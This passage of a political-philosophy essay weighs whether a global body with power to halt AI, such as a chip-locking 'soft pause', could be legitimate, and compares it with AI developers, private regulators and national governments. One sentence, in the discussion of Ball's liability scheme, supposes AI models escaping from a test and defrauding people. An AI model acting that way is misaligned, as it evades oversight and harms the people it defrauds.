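An institution belongs to the lowest level only if it scores the minimum on all four dimensions. Scherz's example is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that settles technical matters such as the use of radio frequencies. The highest level is for institutions whose rules apply directly and which score high on at least one other dimension. The European Union (EU) is there because its law covers many subjects and can bind people and firms without each member state first passing a law of its own. Most other international institutions fall in between. An institution must meet the demands of its own level and of every level below it.

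| Level of power | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Respect them, by committing no violations | Continuing consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium | Promote them, by making a credible effort to ensure that its own rules do not undermine them | A procedure through which people can contest its rules and actions | Consultation with the people its rules affect |
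| High | Protect them against violations by others, with means of enforcement | Representation through democratic states | Rights to take part for both individuals and states |

Entry at every level also requires meeting two conditions from Buchanan and Keohane, comparative benefit and broad transparency (their requirement about information for outsiders).

Buterin's soft pause would score very low on scope, because the signers would decide only whether industrial AI hardware may run. Its domain sensitivity is harder to judge, because weekly codes for chips seem technical but the chips might be reading medical scans or running a country's payroll. Scherz points out that people long described the EU as a technical body too, even though the density of its rules already made that doubtful. The pause's impact would be enormous, since a cut of the size Buterin proposes would affect almost every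 economy, including those of countries with no AI developers.

Applicability decides the level. If the codes do not arrive, the machines stop without a parliament passing a law or a court issuing an order, which is about as direct as an institution's power can be. A company that thinks an EU regulation is invalid can break it and argue its case before a judge, but an operator whose chips have stopped cannot disobey. The soft pause has a narrow scope, but its direct effect and high impact together put it at the highest level.

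Scherz is concerned that an institution with direct effect can sidestep democratic decisions at home. That concern would apply to the chips even though states would have to agree to them first. A parliament that had voted once to require the chips would have no say when the signers later withheld their codes. The members of the EU also agreed to the treaties behind its law, and Scherz still puts it at the highest level.

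The institution that set Miotti and Wasil's global compute cap would probably drop to the medium level if each country wrote the cap into its own law and enforced it through its own courts, because the cap would then apply indirectly. But if other countries cut off the supply of chips to those that refused, making refusal almost impossible, Scherz would treat the cap as if it applied directly.

At the highest level, the three organisations holding Buterin's keys would need representatives of democratic states in charge, ways for individuals and states to take part, and the means to protect human rights where member states failed to. His short description provides for none of this. Showing that the organisations did far better than the developers would not help, because comparative benefit is a condition that even the International Telecommunication Union has to meet, and meeting it by a wide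 margin does not relax the other conditions.

On how states should be represented, Scherz draws on the democratic theorist Thomas Christiano and recommends a voluntary association of democracies. Members must already be democratic, because she expects only democratic states to represent their citizens' interests. This is awkward for a body meant to halt AI, because some important developers, such as DeepSeek, are in China. If the association left China out, it would have to either leave Chinese data centres running or rule people who had no representative in it. If it let China in, one of its most important members would not meet the membership requirement. Scherz says that institutions with both democratic and non-democratic members need further discussion.

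Advocates can make a good reply from Scherz's own premises. People who die in an AI catastrophe have no autonomy left, so if we judge institutions by their risks and benefits for autonomy, preventing the catastrophe should count for a great deal. It is not obvious why so large a benefit should only make the institution eligible to be considered legitimate. Scherz would answer that people's control over the rules is part of legitimacy, not just a way of getting good results. People kept safe by wise guardians still lack political autonomy if they cannot influence those guardians. This seems right for a permanent institution but less convincing for a single year of emergency, and none of her four dimensions measures how long an institution uses its power. However, the locked chips and the keys would still exist after the year ended.

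Scherz also thinks that what an institution owes the public depends partly on its purpose. Courts have to be impartial, so they may rightly be less accountable than other institutions with the same power. The signers could ask for similar independence, arguing that nobody wants them to lobby for votes while they assess a warning sign. But Scherz says we must also check whether a court is in fact making law, so the signers would still need the separation of lawmaker from judge that the Kantian argument requires.

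### The footnote on coercion

Buchanan and Keohane's lower bar suits a halt body better, but they designed it for institutions that generally lack coercive power. In the footnote where Buchanan and Keohane set aside the stronger notion of legitimacy usually applied to states, they give that notion three parts:

1. The people under the institution have a moral obligation to comply with all its rules, and not merely a moral reason to.
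2. The institution may use coercion to make them comply.
3. It may also use coercion to keep others from operating in its field.

This is very close to what Simmons means by legitimacy, and the footnote cites a book he co-wrote as an example.

A body using Buterin's locked chips would need a right to coerce operators, and a consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI would also need a right to keep everyone else out. A grim alternative might excuse a serious fault in an institution that coerces no one without excusing the same fault in one that uses force. Advocates would need a separate argument that emergencies lower the bar for coercion too. Many people think governments may use exceptional force in emergencies, so such an argument is not hopeless, but Buchanan and Keohane do not supply it.

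An advocate can point out that the footnote says only that global institutions "generally" lack coercive power. The paper discusses the UN Security Council and mentions that its sanctions committee's blacklists can harm individuals, so the paper's standard seems meant to cover at least some institutions that coerce people. The paper also doubts that the strong notion is the only suitable one even for states, now that bodies like the EU share powers that once belonged to a single government. This leaves room for an intermediate notion, such as a right to use force for one narrow purpose without a claim to general obedience.

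Someone would still have to specify what an institution must do to earn the right to rule. The highest level in Scherz's scheme is one detailed proposal. Scherz suspects that some UN powers belong at that level too, including peace enforcement and the procedures for removing people from UN lists.

In a conference paper, *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) criticises the whole benefit-based approach. He objects that Buchanan and Keohane treat international institutions as tools for the common welfare and differences in power between states as anomalies, when such differences help shape those institutions. He wants us to ask to whom an institution's authority is justified, not only which benefits justify it.

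A halt might reduce the danger for every country but require some to give up much more than others. A country that had just built its first large data centre could lose its chance to catch up, while one whose companies already led the field, and whose diplomats had drafted the treaty, might keep its lead. A net gain for the world does not give people in the first country a reason to accept the second country's terms. An advocate could offer them money or a vote, and either would go some way towards justifying the terms to them, but that justification would come from the offer and not from the comparison with the developers.

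### Do developers rule anyone?

Advocates may ask why the halt body must meet all these standards when the developers meet none of them. One answer is that developers do not claim to rule. Scherz treats the right to rule as what the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called a power, an ability to change other people's rights and duties. A developer who releases a model gives nobody a new duty, whereas a legitimate halt body that orders a shutdown gives an operator who was free to run her machines a duty to stop them.

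On this view, the developers are like a drunk driver, who endangers other people on the road but claims no authority over them. The driver should stop, but the fact that nobody elected him does not give a mandate to whoever takes away his keys. If the analogy holds, the developers' lack of legitimacy does not make a body with power to halt them any more legitimate, because that body would claim a right to rule and the developers do not.

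The philosopher Seth Lazar would say that people can govern without giving commands. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) imagines a virtual world called Pre-Emptopolis, where the software makes every forbidden act impossible. Its inhabitants cannot steal or send a message the designers have ruled out. They have no laws to obey, because nobody can disobey, but they can still ask what gave the designers the right to choose. Lazar thinks developers do something similar when they train a chatbot to refuse, for example, to explain how to make a bomb, since this removes an option from everyone who uses it. He calls this governing, by which he means settling the norms of a community or institution, putting them into practice and enforcing them if necessary.

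He argues that weighing costs and benefits is not enough to justify governing power. We also have to ask whether those who hold it follow proper procedures and are the right people to hold it. He thinks the authority to govern must come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. His example of power without such authority is Facebook's Oversight Board. He finds its decisions often reasonable and its procedures apparently impeccable. But its power comes from the company's own decision to create it, so he concludes that it has no authority to govern.

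Other writers make the same complaint about developers. Anthropic publishes the principles it trains its models to follow, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes this transparency from democratic authorisation, since people who can read the rules may have had no part in making them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes how companies exercise public authority in practice when they set rules over things like speech and opportunity, without the usual ways of getting the public's authorisation. It proposes binding legal limits on the companies' rulebooks and ways for affected people to contest them. National governments could provide both, so someone could accept all of this criticism and see no need for a halt body.

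Lazar's lecture establishes that developers govern their users. But an AI catastrophe could also kill a farmer who has never used a chatbot. Lazar and Pascal's argument in *AGI and Democracy* (2024) comes closer to covering him. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. They argue that building AGI would affect everyone, but that a few people at a few companies are now deciding whether to do it. A company's board cannot represent all the societies that AGI would change. Inviting public comment does not help much, because the company still decides which questions are open. Lazar and Pascal want a democratic decision on whether to build AGI at all, and give human cloning as an example of a technology that societies have held back.

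This is a strong case that developers lack authorisation for a choice that belongs to everyone, but a weaker case that they rule the farmer. The people who developed the car and the contraceptive pill also changed how everyone lived without a vote, and we would not normally say they governed the world. The demand for a democratic decision could also count against a halt body. If the voters of several democracies chose to build AGI and the signers stopped them, the signers would override the kind of decision Lazar and Pascal ask for.

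Pre-Emptopolis is a problem for the halt body as well. A chip that stops without the signers' codes removes the option of disobeying, so on Lazar's account the signers would be governing even if, as advocates might say, they give nobody orders and only control some hardware. They would therefore need authorisation just as much as the developers do.

Lazar allows an exception for emergencies, which is the part of his account most useful to advocates. When a threat is grave and urgent, unaccountable power may be the only way to achieve something important enough to outweigh the objections to it. But the objections remain, and he thinks outweighing them is not enough if we could resolve them without unreasonable sacrifice. Buterin's chips would have to be in place well before anyone needed them, so the founders of a halt body would have time to seek democratic authorisation. If they had not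 tried, it would be harder for them to plead an emergency.

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to judge both sides without deciding whether developers govern. In the republican tradition he defends, people are free when nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives. A servant with a kind master is unfree, because the master could become cruel whenever he liked. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI and technology companies, and emphasises that even unused power can make people unfree.

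In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) extends the republican ideal of non-domination from individuals to whole peoples, arguing that no people should be dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. According to *The Domination of States* (2016), he starts from the premise that anyone who dominates a state thereby dominates its citizens.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies Pettit's test to the developers' voluntary safety commitments. It credits the companies with investing more in safety than any law required. But they design the commitments themselves, define the risks and choose how to test for them, and the people affected have no practical way to contest a decision to release a model. The paper concludes that this is domination in Pettit's precise sense. Applying the word "interference" to the farmer stretches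 it a little, because he faces only a chance of harm. Still, his safety depends on decisions he cannot contest, whether or not the people making them claim any authority over him.

This largely answers the objection that the two sides cannot be compared, because both developers and a halt body can have uncontrolled power. The halt body may still compare badly. Pettit names international agencies alongside corporations as possible dominators. If three organisations could stop the world's AI hardware and nobody else controlled them, they would dominate everyone who depended on it, even if they never withheld a code. Replacing the developers with these organisations would change who dominates. Advocates can reply that founders could give the public ways to contest a new body's decisions from the beginning, which may be easier than winning the same control over companies that belong to their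 shareholders. If so, the case for the body depends on whether the public actually has that control.

Lazar rejects Pettit's ideal, which gives advocates another reply. He thinks that removing every possibility of domination is neither achievable nor desirable, and that liberty depends on how likely people are to suffer wrongful interference. By this measure, a halt body that would probably never misuse its switch could leave people freer than developers who might well cause a disaster. Comparison would then matter again, but only for liberty. Lazar also cares whether people stand as equals and govern themselves together, and a low chance of misuse would not give the operator in Osaka any say over her machines.

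## The case that developers are the more accountable side

If the company whose AI model she rents raises its prices or its answers get worse, the operator in Osaka can cancel the contract and go to a rival, but she would have no such option with a halt body. Some people think differences like this show that the comparison actually favors developers. They argue that developers already answer to customers, courts and elected governments, while a world authority would answer to hardly anyone.

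The fullest statements of this view come from American writers who favour light regulation. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls control of AI by a worldwide regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He was writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government-licensed private organisations regulate developers. US officials have also rejected global control of AI at the United Nations. None of them makes the whole case, and Ball would probably reject parts of it.

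### Who has to prove what

Thierer starts from "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to research and develop new AI without asking permission. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which restricts a technology until a regulator has approved it. Some advocates of regulation have proposed "unlawfulness by default" for AI, under which developers would have to show that a technology was not harmful, and then certify it themselves or obtain approval before releasing it.

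Thierer thinks such rules cause harm that nobody sees, including products that never appear, higher prices and fewer jobs. Engineers also learn by trial and error, so a rule against trials prevents that learning. He cites nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation as American industries that regulation held back in this way.

His case rests on what precaution costs. Someone who shares his starting point can add a moral claim about force:

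1. Anyone who forces other people to stop what they are doing must justify it, and people do not have to justify themselves in advance to be left alone.
2. Building and releasing software forces nobody to do anything.
3. A halt body would force developers, and everyone else who uses the same chips, to stop.
4. Therefore supporters of a halt body must show that AI does serious harm, and developers may carry on until they do.

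Most people accept something like the first premise in ordinary life. An official needs a reason to close a shop, but the shopkeeper doesn't need one to stay open. The conclusion is too strong, though, because the passer-by who disarms the man with the revolver needs evidence of danger, not of harm already done. The premise also doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A court needs very strong proof to send someone to prison, but an aviation authority may ground a type of aircraft after two unexplained crashes. Supporters of a halt body could therefore accept the burden of proof and argue that the warnings from AI companies' own leaders provide much of the evidence they need.

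Waiting for harm is a particularly bad rule when nobody can undo the harm. Thierer quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that our approach to existential risks (risks to humanity's survival) "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Thierer partly agrees. He writes that precautionary restraints are easiest to justify when harms are, for example, highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may need some. So part of his disagreement with a supporter of a halt body is about whether advanced AI in general poses such harms.

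The US government rejects the concern about existential risk. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation". People who agree with him will think supporters of a halt body are far from meeting their burden of proof, while people who take Amodei's estimate seriously will think they met it some time ago.

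Thierer distrusts such predictions because earlier ones failed. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end before the end of the century unless a single world government held a monopoly of major weapons. No world government appeared, and humanity survived. This is a reasonable warning against demanding a world authority whenever intelligent people are frightened, but it is only one case, and people can discuss it only because it ended well. The world also didn't leave nuclear weapons entirely to the countries that built them. Thierer credits international efforts with helping to cut the number of weapons from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, although he says nobody can tell how much of the fall they caused.

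His better reply is that a halt would have victims too. New technology can reduce old dangers, and if a soft pause delayed a cure by a year, the people it would have saved would die. This is a serious objection to a halt, but it makes the burden of proof less useful to developers. If the signers must answer for deaths caused by stopping, developers must answer for deaths caused by carrying on. We would have to weigh the two dangers against each other, without giving either side the benefit of the doubt.

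### Leaving a company and leaving a world body

A company that treats its customers badly may lose their business. Its engineers can resign and its investors can sell their shares. None of them has to persuade a majority or wait for an election, and because they might leave, the company has a reason to treat them well. A world body would not have that reason, since people would be under its power wherever they went.

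Ball comes nearest to this argument when he discusses regulators. Almost everyone assumes that regulation has to be a government monopoly, and he asks how many other things of similar value we would entrust to a monopoly. He wants several private regulators to compete, so that a developer could choose one and switch to another. Developers could then leave a bad regulator, but the public would still have no way to escape the risks from a dangerous developer.

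Customers hold companies to account in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, since they can judge a product by using it and penalise the seller by leaving. But a farmer who has never used a chatbot can't penalise an AI company this way. A hospital choosing between two AI companies will compare price and accuracy, which don't measure how much danger each company's next model poses to strangers. If most customers prefer whichever developer releases new models fastest, they may even penalise a more careful developer by leaving it.

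Ball accepts that developers have a lasting role in preventing major harms to "uninvolved third parties", people who are neither users nor developers. He also thinks it unjust to leave the police and taxpayers to deal with all AI misuse after it happens.

A defender of developers could reply that the farmer would not be able to leave a halt body either. The defender would conclude that developers are still more accountable, because they answer to some people and a halt body answers to none. But people can hold an institution to account even when they cannot leave it. Most people cannot easily escape the laws of their own country, which is one reason they should have a vote. By the same reasoning, a halt body would owe people an unusually strong say in what it did. This condition is demanding, but it does not rule out every possible halt body.

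States, unlike individuals, can sometimes leave an international arrangement. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and Thierer uses the history of arms control, including this case, to argue that AI treaties would not restrain rogue states. But critics cannot fairly complain that the same halt body is both ineffective and impossible to leave. A body that any state could leave freely might be ineffective, but it would trap nobody. If the signers could keep locking the chips of a country that had left, the body would be effective and the complaint about exit would be strong. A soft pause seems to need this second kind of body, whose restrictions no state can escape by leaving.

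The bolder argument that customers who keep using AI have agreed to its risks is only partly right. A person who buys an airline ticket accepts the ordinary risks of flying, and a person who asks a chatbot for legal advice perhaps accepts that it may be wrong. But the passenger has not agreed to anything on behalf of the people who live under the flight path, or to a dangerous new aircraft that the airline is building with her money, particularly if she has never heard of it.

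Subscribing to an AI product is not evidence that a customer accepts the danger of a worldwide catastrophe. Refusing to use AI would not protect anyone from that danger, so someone who thinks the developers are reckless might still use their products every day rather than lose the benefits.

Defenders of developers can more modestly claim that heavy use shows how much people value AI. This is a good reason to count what users would lose in a halt, but it is not permission for whatever the developers do next.

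### Permission from elected governments

Developers, unlike a halt body, are subject to governments. The US Congress could ban large training runs. If it chooses not to, a defender of developers can say that elected representatives have considered the danger and decided to allow it. A halt body that stopped the runs anyway would be overruling voters.

Ball argues that legislatures should make such decisions. AI threatens the income of many powerful groups, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. If a single agency controlled AI, all of them would lobby it, perhaps for a rule that a licensed professional must check any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Ball thinks weighing these interests against everyone else's is a political task, which politicians should do openly instead of passing it to an agency that looks technical. He is writing about a national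 regulator, but the worry seems greater for a world body, which no single electorate could instruct or abolish.

The US government has applied similar reasoning to international control. Axios (2025) quotes Kratsios as telling the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the US held that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes Security Council members as divided over whether to centralise governance or leave it to each country. Kratsios repeated the rejection in February 2026 while speaking for the American delegation at a summit in New Delhi (Daily Tribune, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*,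 2026).

President Trump went further at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, though reports differ over one word. In Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard as *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he opposed "any form of robust regulation". AFP's report, carried by Hürriyet Daily News as *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". In the first wording he rejects strong rules of any kind, and in the second only global rules. But in both versions he went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence, which would seem to cover strict American laws too.

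Trump also said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. Such a statement from an elected president is better evidence of a democratic decision than silence would be. But it was a speech, not a law, and Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that the excerpts the White House press pool circulated announced no new order, bill or rule change. By Ball's standard, the decision belongs to Congress. If Congress debated a ban and voted it down, that would clearly be a decision, but if it never voted, it might have chosen to wait or been deadlocked. Ball expects that AI companies could have a great deal of political influence, which makes it harder to read inaction as the will of the voters.

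The larger problem is that even a clear vote cannot give permission on behalf of people in other countries. If voters in one country allow a factory to poison a river that flows into the country next door, the vote may settle what the factory owes its fellow citizens, but the neighbours have not agreed to anything. Similarly, Congress can accept a risk for Americans, but the operator in Osaka has no vote for Congress. Her own government could ban a dangerous American model in Japan, but the ban would not protect her from a catastrophe that began in California.

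The principle that each country should choose its own AI policy therefore supports both sides. It protects the United States from a world regulator, but it also seems to give Japan grounds to complain if American companies expose its people to a danger they have rejected. Ball accepts that a country's right to decide how to use AI has limits, though he thinks they are very wide and set only by truly catastrophic or existential harms. But he sees no current way to set up a global system, given the rivalry between the United States and China, and doubts that anyone could enforce those limits without monitoring every use of AI in the world.

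The United States does not leave other countries' computing power entirely to them, either. Ball describes how American controls on chip exports grew within about two years from a narrow effort to keep advanced chips from China into rules for large data centres in every country. Business Standard reports that shortly before Trump's speech the government introduced new licensing rules for advanced chips in data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. A defender of these controls could fairly distinguish refusing to sell a product from ruling the buyer when there are other sellers. The distinction is weaker when a country has no other source of the best chips, because people there then depend on a decision made by a government they did not elect.

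The best reply for defenders of developers is that a halt body might represent foreigners no better. Nobody in Osaka would have elected Buterin's signers, and Japan can at least negotiate with Washington. This is a good objection to a self-appointed body, but it is less convincing against one that elected governments create by treaty. If Congress can give developers permission by declining to stop them, Congress and the Japanese parliament can presumably agree to let someone else stop them. The argument from democratic permission therefore supports whatever elected governments decide, and for now the American government has decided against global control.

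Thierer argues that attempts at control will fail because companies and researchers increasingly move to whichever country treats them best, which he calls "innovation arbitrage". But if developers can move so easily, they can also escape the legislatures and courts that are supposed to hold them accountable. It is therefore awkward for a defender of developers to argue both that a halt would fail because developers can move and that national governments have them firmly under control.

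### Private regulators with public oversight

Ball doubts that ordinary government regulation can keep up with AI. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and legislatures may starve them of money even when both parties support their work. He gives the office that enforces America's chip controls as an example, since it had outdated computer systems and too little funding. His alternative has five main parts:

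1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private regulators that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. Developers choose whether to seek certification, and from which regulator.
3. Each regulator writes safety and security standards and audits the developers it certifies once a year.
4. Certified developers gain protection from lawsuits over harm done by people who misuse their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
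5. A regulator can withdraw certification from a developer that breaks the standards, and the commission can withdraw the licence of a negligent regulator.

Ball expects competing regulators to try new methods, including using AI to test and monitor AI. He also argues that private organisations work across borders more easily than governments do. A treaty body would have many of the weaknesses of a national agency, and might need dozens of governments to agree before it could change a rule.

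A global compute cap like the one Miotti and Wasil proposed could be hard to update as AI changes. Ball points out that many rules based on a threshold for the model would have missed "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most advanced but gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. A private regulator could rewrite its standards within weeks of noticing the gap, while diplomats might still be arguing about the number in a treaty when the next technique arrived. Advocates of a halt body could propose letting its staff adjust the number, but those staff would then have more power and less democratic instruction.

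Ball is also sceptical about controlling AI through hardware. He mentions the idea of a "Compute Reserve", which would raise or lower the world's supply of computing power much as a central bank manages the money supply. This resembles a permanent version of the soft pause. He objects to further chip controls because they give rival countries another reason to build their own chips, and the controls stop working once those chips are available.

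If regulators compete, developers may choose the most lenient one. Ball would discourage this by penalizing developers for one another's misconduct. Suppose companies A and B both use a lax regulator, and B's model causes a major disaster. The commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and A then loses its legal protection too. A therefore has a reason to avoid lax regulators. This might work well for ordinary harms, but a penalty after the disaster comes too late for the worst harms feared from AI. To prevent those, the scheme would depend on the commission's audits finding the negligence beforehand. And if most of the industry used one regulator, officials might hesitate to close it.

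The legal protection complicates the claim that developers answer to the courts. Ball calls tort liability, which lets injured people sue for compensation, America's default way of governing advanced AI development, but he thinks it works badly when the harm comes from a customer's misuse. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and starts to sell it. If the seller were liable for everything anyone did with that intelligence, nobody could afford to sell the water. He also thinks that judges and juries without expertise would end up writing the first safety standards case by case, after accidents had happened.

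The spring is a good reason not to hold a developer responsible for every crime that involves its model. It is less persuasive when the developer could have prevented the misuse cheaply, which is when a bystander most needs to be able to sue. Under Ball's scheme, if a fraudster used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim usually could not sue the developer and would have to hope that the private regulator had set high enough standards. In Buchanan and Keohane's terms, the power to penalise would pass from the injured person to an organisation the developer had chosen.

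Ball replies that the present system often fails victims anyway, since only about half the money courts award in such cases reaches them. Developers would also remain liable for what their models did when no one was misusing them, such as escaping from a test and defrauding people. And he is willing to adjust the protection, for example by applying it only to harms below $500 million in damage or below a certain number of deaths. People could then still sue over a catastrophe, though few companies could pay for the damage.

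Private regulators would not do the main job of a halt body. Developers do not have to join Ball's scheme, and a regulator that thought a training run was too dangerous could withdraw the developer's certificate but could not stop the run. Ball hopes only for "a modicum of order" and says that nobody has the option of absolute control over AI. Thierer prefers soft law, meaning voluntary standards and codes of conduct. He would even consider an international AI organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as long as the practices it promoted were voluntary. He therefore objects more to the power to compel than to a world body itself.

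Ball leaves room for compulsion if AI one day becomes so capable that it needs a global system of control. He wants the United States to have working institutions at home by then, because he expects the chances for international agreement to be brief. A supporter of a halt body could accept building domestic institutions first, but the evidence that persuades governments to act might arrive too late for them to build anything.

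## Which alternative the body should be compared with

Ball's licensed regulators would be neither developers left to themselves nor a world authority with a switch. If an arrangement like that could work, a halt body that does better than the developers has beaten only one of its rivals, and perhaps the weakest. The choice of baseline can therefore decide the argument, and there are four main candidates:

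1. today's arrangements, meaning the laws, promises and habits that govern AI now;
2. the likely future without the body, over the years in which it would have operated;
3. the best feasible alternative, meaning the best other arrangement that somebody could really set up;
4. a world in which nobody wrongs anybody, where no one exposes other people to dangers they have a right to be free from.

### From today's arrangements to a just world

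Today's arrangements are the easiest alternative to observe, but under them developers no longer decide alone. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One government had cut most of the world off from these models without needing a halt body. That weakens the complaint that nobody can stop a developer, but the operator in Osaka still has no more say in the US government's decisions than in Anthropic's.

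Comparing an institution only with what we have, or with having nothing, invites status quo bias. Scherz points out that any institution which did some good would then pass, and nobody would need to consider how to improve it. A halt body that made AI slightly safer would pass even if a better design were available. So would the developers, since their products do some good too. Standards of legitimacy also rise as people learn what is possible. Scherz gives the example of eighteenth-century democracies, in which only men could vote. She thinks they were not illegitimate then, but most people would now call a state illegitimate if it denied women the vote, partly because we know that universal suffrage works.

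A second problem is that the starting point may already be full of wrongs. Scherz takes this point from the philosopher Thomas Pogge, citing his *Severe Poverty as a Human Rights Violation*. If a landlord who has been illegally cutting off a tenant's heating three days a week offers to cut it off only two, the tenant is better off than last month but owes him no thanks. Similarly, if developers wrong people by endangering them, a body that removes a tenth of the danger looks like a benefactor only because things were so bad before.

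Pogge's own baseline is the fourth. In a reply to Mathias Risse, a critic of his work on poverty, Pogge says that rich countries harm the global poor insofar as the poor are worse off than anyone would be under a just global order. Because people disagree about justice, he sets only a minimal requirement, that whoever imposes institutions on people must design them to fulfill human rights as far as is reasonably possible. If a feasible design would leave fewer people in severe poverty, the present design is unjust and imposing it does harm, even if the poor are better off than their grandparents were.

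Applied to AI, the argument would be that developers, and governments that leave them alone, wrong the public if workable rules could have made people much safer without unreasonable sacrifice. They could not defend themselves by pointing out that AI has also made the public richer. The same argument applies to a halt body. If a less disruptive design would give the same protection, a body that switches off the operator's storm forecasts wrongs her, however much better it does than the developers.

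The fourth baseline, a world where nobody endangered anyone, is useful for working out who has a complaint and who should pay. In that world the operator would still be running her machines, which is a reason for the people who made a pause necessary to compensate her for the lost year. The baseline is much less useful for deciding what kind of institution to build, because nobody can choose that world and every real institution would fall short of it.

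To measure what difference a halt body would make, we need the second baseline, the future we expect without it. A town deciding whether to build a flood wall should likewise consider the floods it expects over the next fifty years. The comparative argument's premise that developers will go on making the choices is therefore a forecast, and a hard one to make. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) introduced a panel held in Washington on 11 September 2026, two weeks before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. Anyone describing the future without a halt body that week had to guess what, if anything, the two presidents would agree. An advocate who used the present as the baseline would overstate the body's benefit if stricter laws were coming anyway, and understate it if the race was about to get worse.

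The second baseline is flawed because it treats bad behaviour as a fixed fact. Suppose a government could easily pass a good safety law but has no intention of doing so. The likely future without a halt body is then grim, which helps the case for the body, and the government could even cite its own inaction to justify a seat on the body's council. Forecasts should reflect what people will probably do, but when we judge what they ought to set up, we also have to consider what they could do.

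The third baseline seems right for that judgment. Comparative benefit also requires it, because that condition involves comparing the body with rival institutions as well as with having no institution. The result of the comparison then depends on what "feasible" means.

### What makes an alternative feasible

Scherz is interested in the kind of feasibility that depends on economic, institutional, cultural and perhaps psychological obstacles. A world parliament would break no law of nature, but a diplomat would still call it infeasible because of such obstacles. These obstacles differ from one agent to another and change over time. The US Congress can do things that a charity in Nairobi cannot, and what Congress does this year affects what it can do in five years.

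She therefore argues that a rival puts an existing institution's legitimacy in doubt only if it is *clearly feasible*, which means that a particular agent would very probably succeed in creating it within a particular time. Otherwise, people might stop complying with a mediocre institution in favor of a better one that never arrives, and end up with neither. She admits that such judgments are uncertain and much easier to make in hindsight. Some cases are clear, however. For example, a state that took the vote away from women today could hardly claim that equal suffrage was impractical.

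Even a clearly feasible rival counts against an existing institution only if it is better by more than the losses people would suffer in moving to it. These transition costs, which Scherz subtracts from the rival's benefits, can include a period of insecurity, the time it takes to learn new rules, and the waste while two systems overlap. Getting many countries to coordinate through one institution is already an achievement, and a slightly better replacement would not justify giving it up.

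This gives the existing institution an advantage, but not a permanent one. Buchanan and Keohane add that an institution can lose legitimacy if it persistently refuses to improve when it could, because this suggests that its leaders are either grossly incompetent or not serious about the job. They mention the UN Commission on Human Rights, which was discredited because its members included notorious abusers such as Libya, which chaired it in 2003.

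The current arrangement is a mixture of company policies, national laws and export controls. The halt body does not exist yet, so under Scherz's rule it is one of the challengers and has to be clearly feasible itself. Its advocates tend to treat feasibility as a test only for its rivals, but they also need to show who would very probably create the body, and by when. At the end of 2026 it would be hard to name such an agent. The American government has rejected central control of AI by any international body, and Buterin's chips would need years to replace older machines.

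Scherz's test was meant for institutions that claim a right to rule, and developers mostly don't claim one, so if a halt body fails it, that does not prove that we should leave developers alone. Feasibility can also change, since a government that calls a treaty impossible and so never negotiates one helps to make it impossible. But under the test, an advocate cannot dismiss other schemes as unrealistic while taking the treaty behind the halt body for granted.

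### Assurance in place of coercion

Some writers think the choice between private developers and a global body with power to halt AI is false. Landemore and Tang (2026) make the most developed case for this in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They published the essay on 23 September 2026, soon after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said the pace of AI should ease, and after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international slowdown. They start by asking why the race continues if so many of the people in it want it to slow.

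They answer that American companies are racing each other within a larger race between the United States and China. Companies and officials use the race with China to excuse the one at home. Their main argument against binding domestic rules is that China will win if America slows down.

Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a *stag hunt* than to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so somebody with power over both would have to stop them. In a stag hunt, a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay in position. Each of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. All of them would rather have the stag, and a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will. For AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and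 the hare is a temporary lead.

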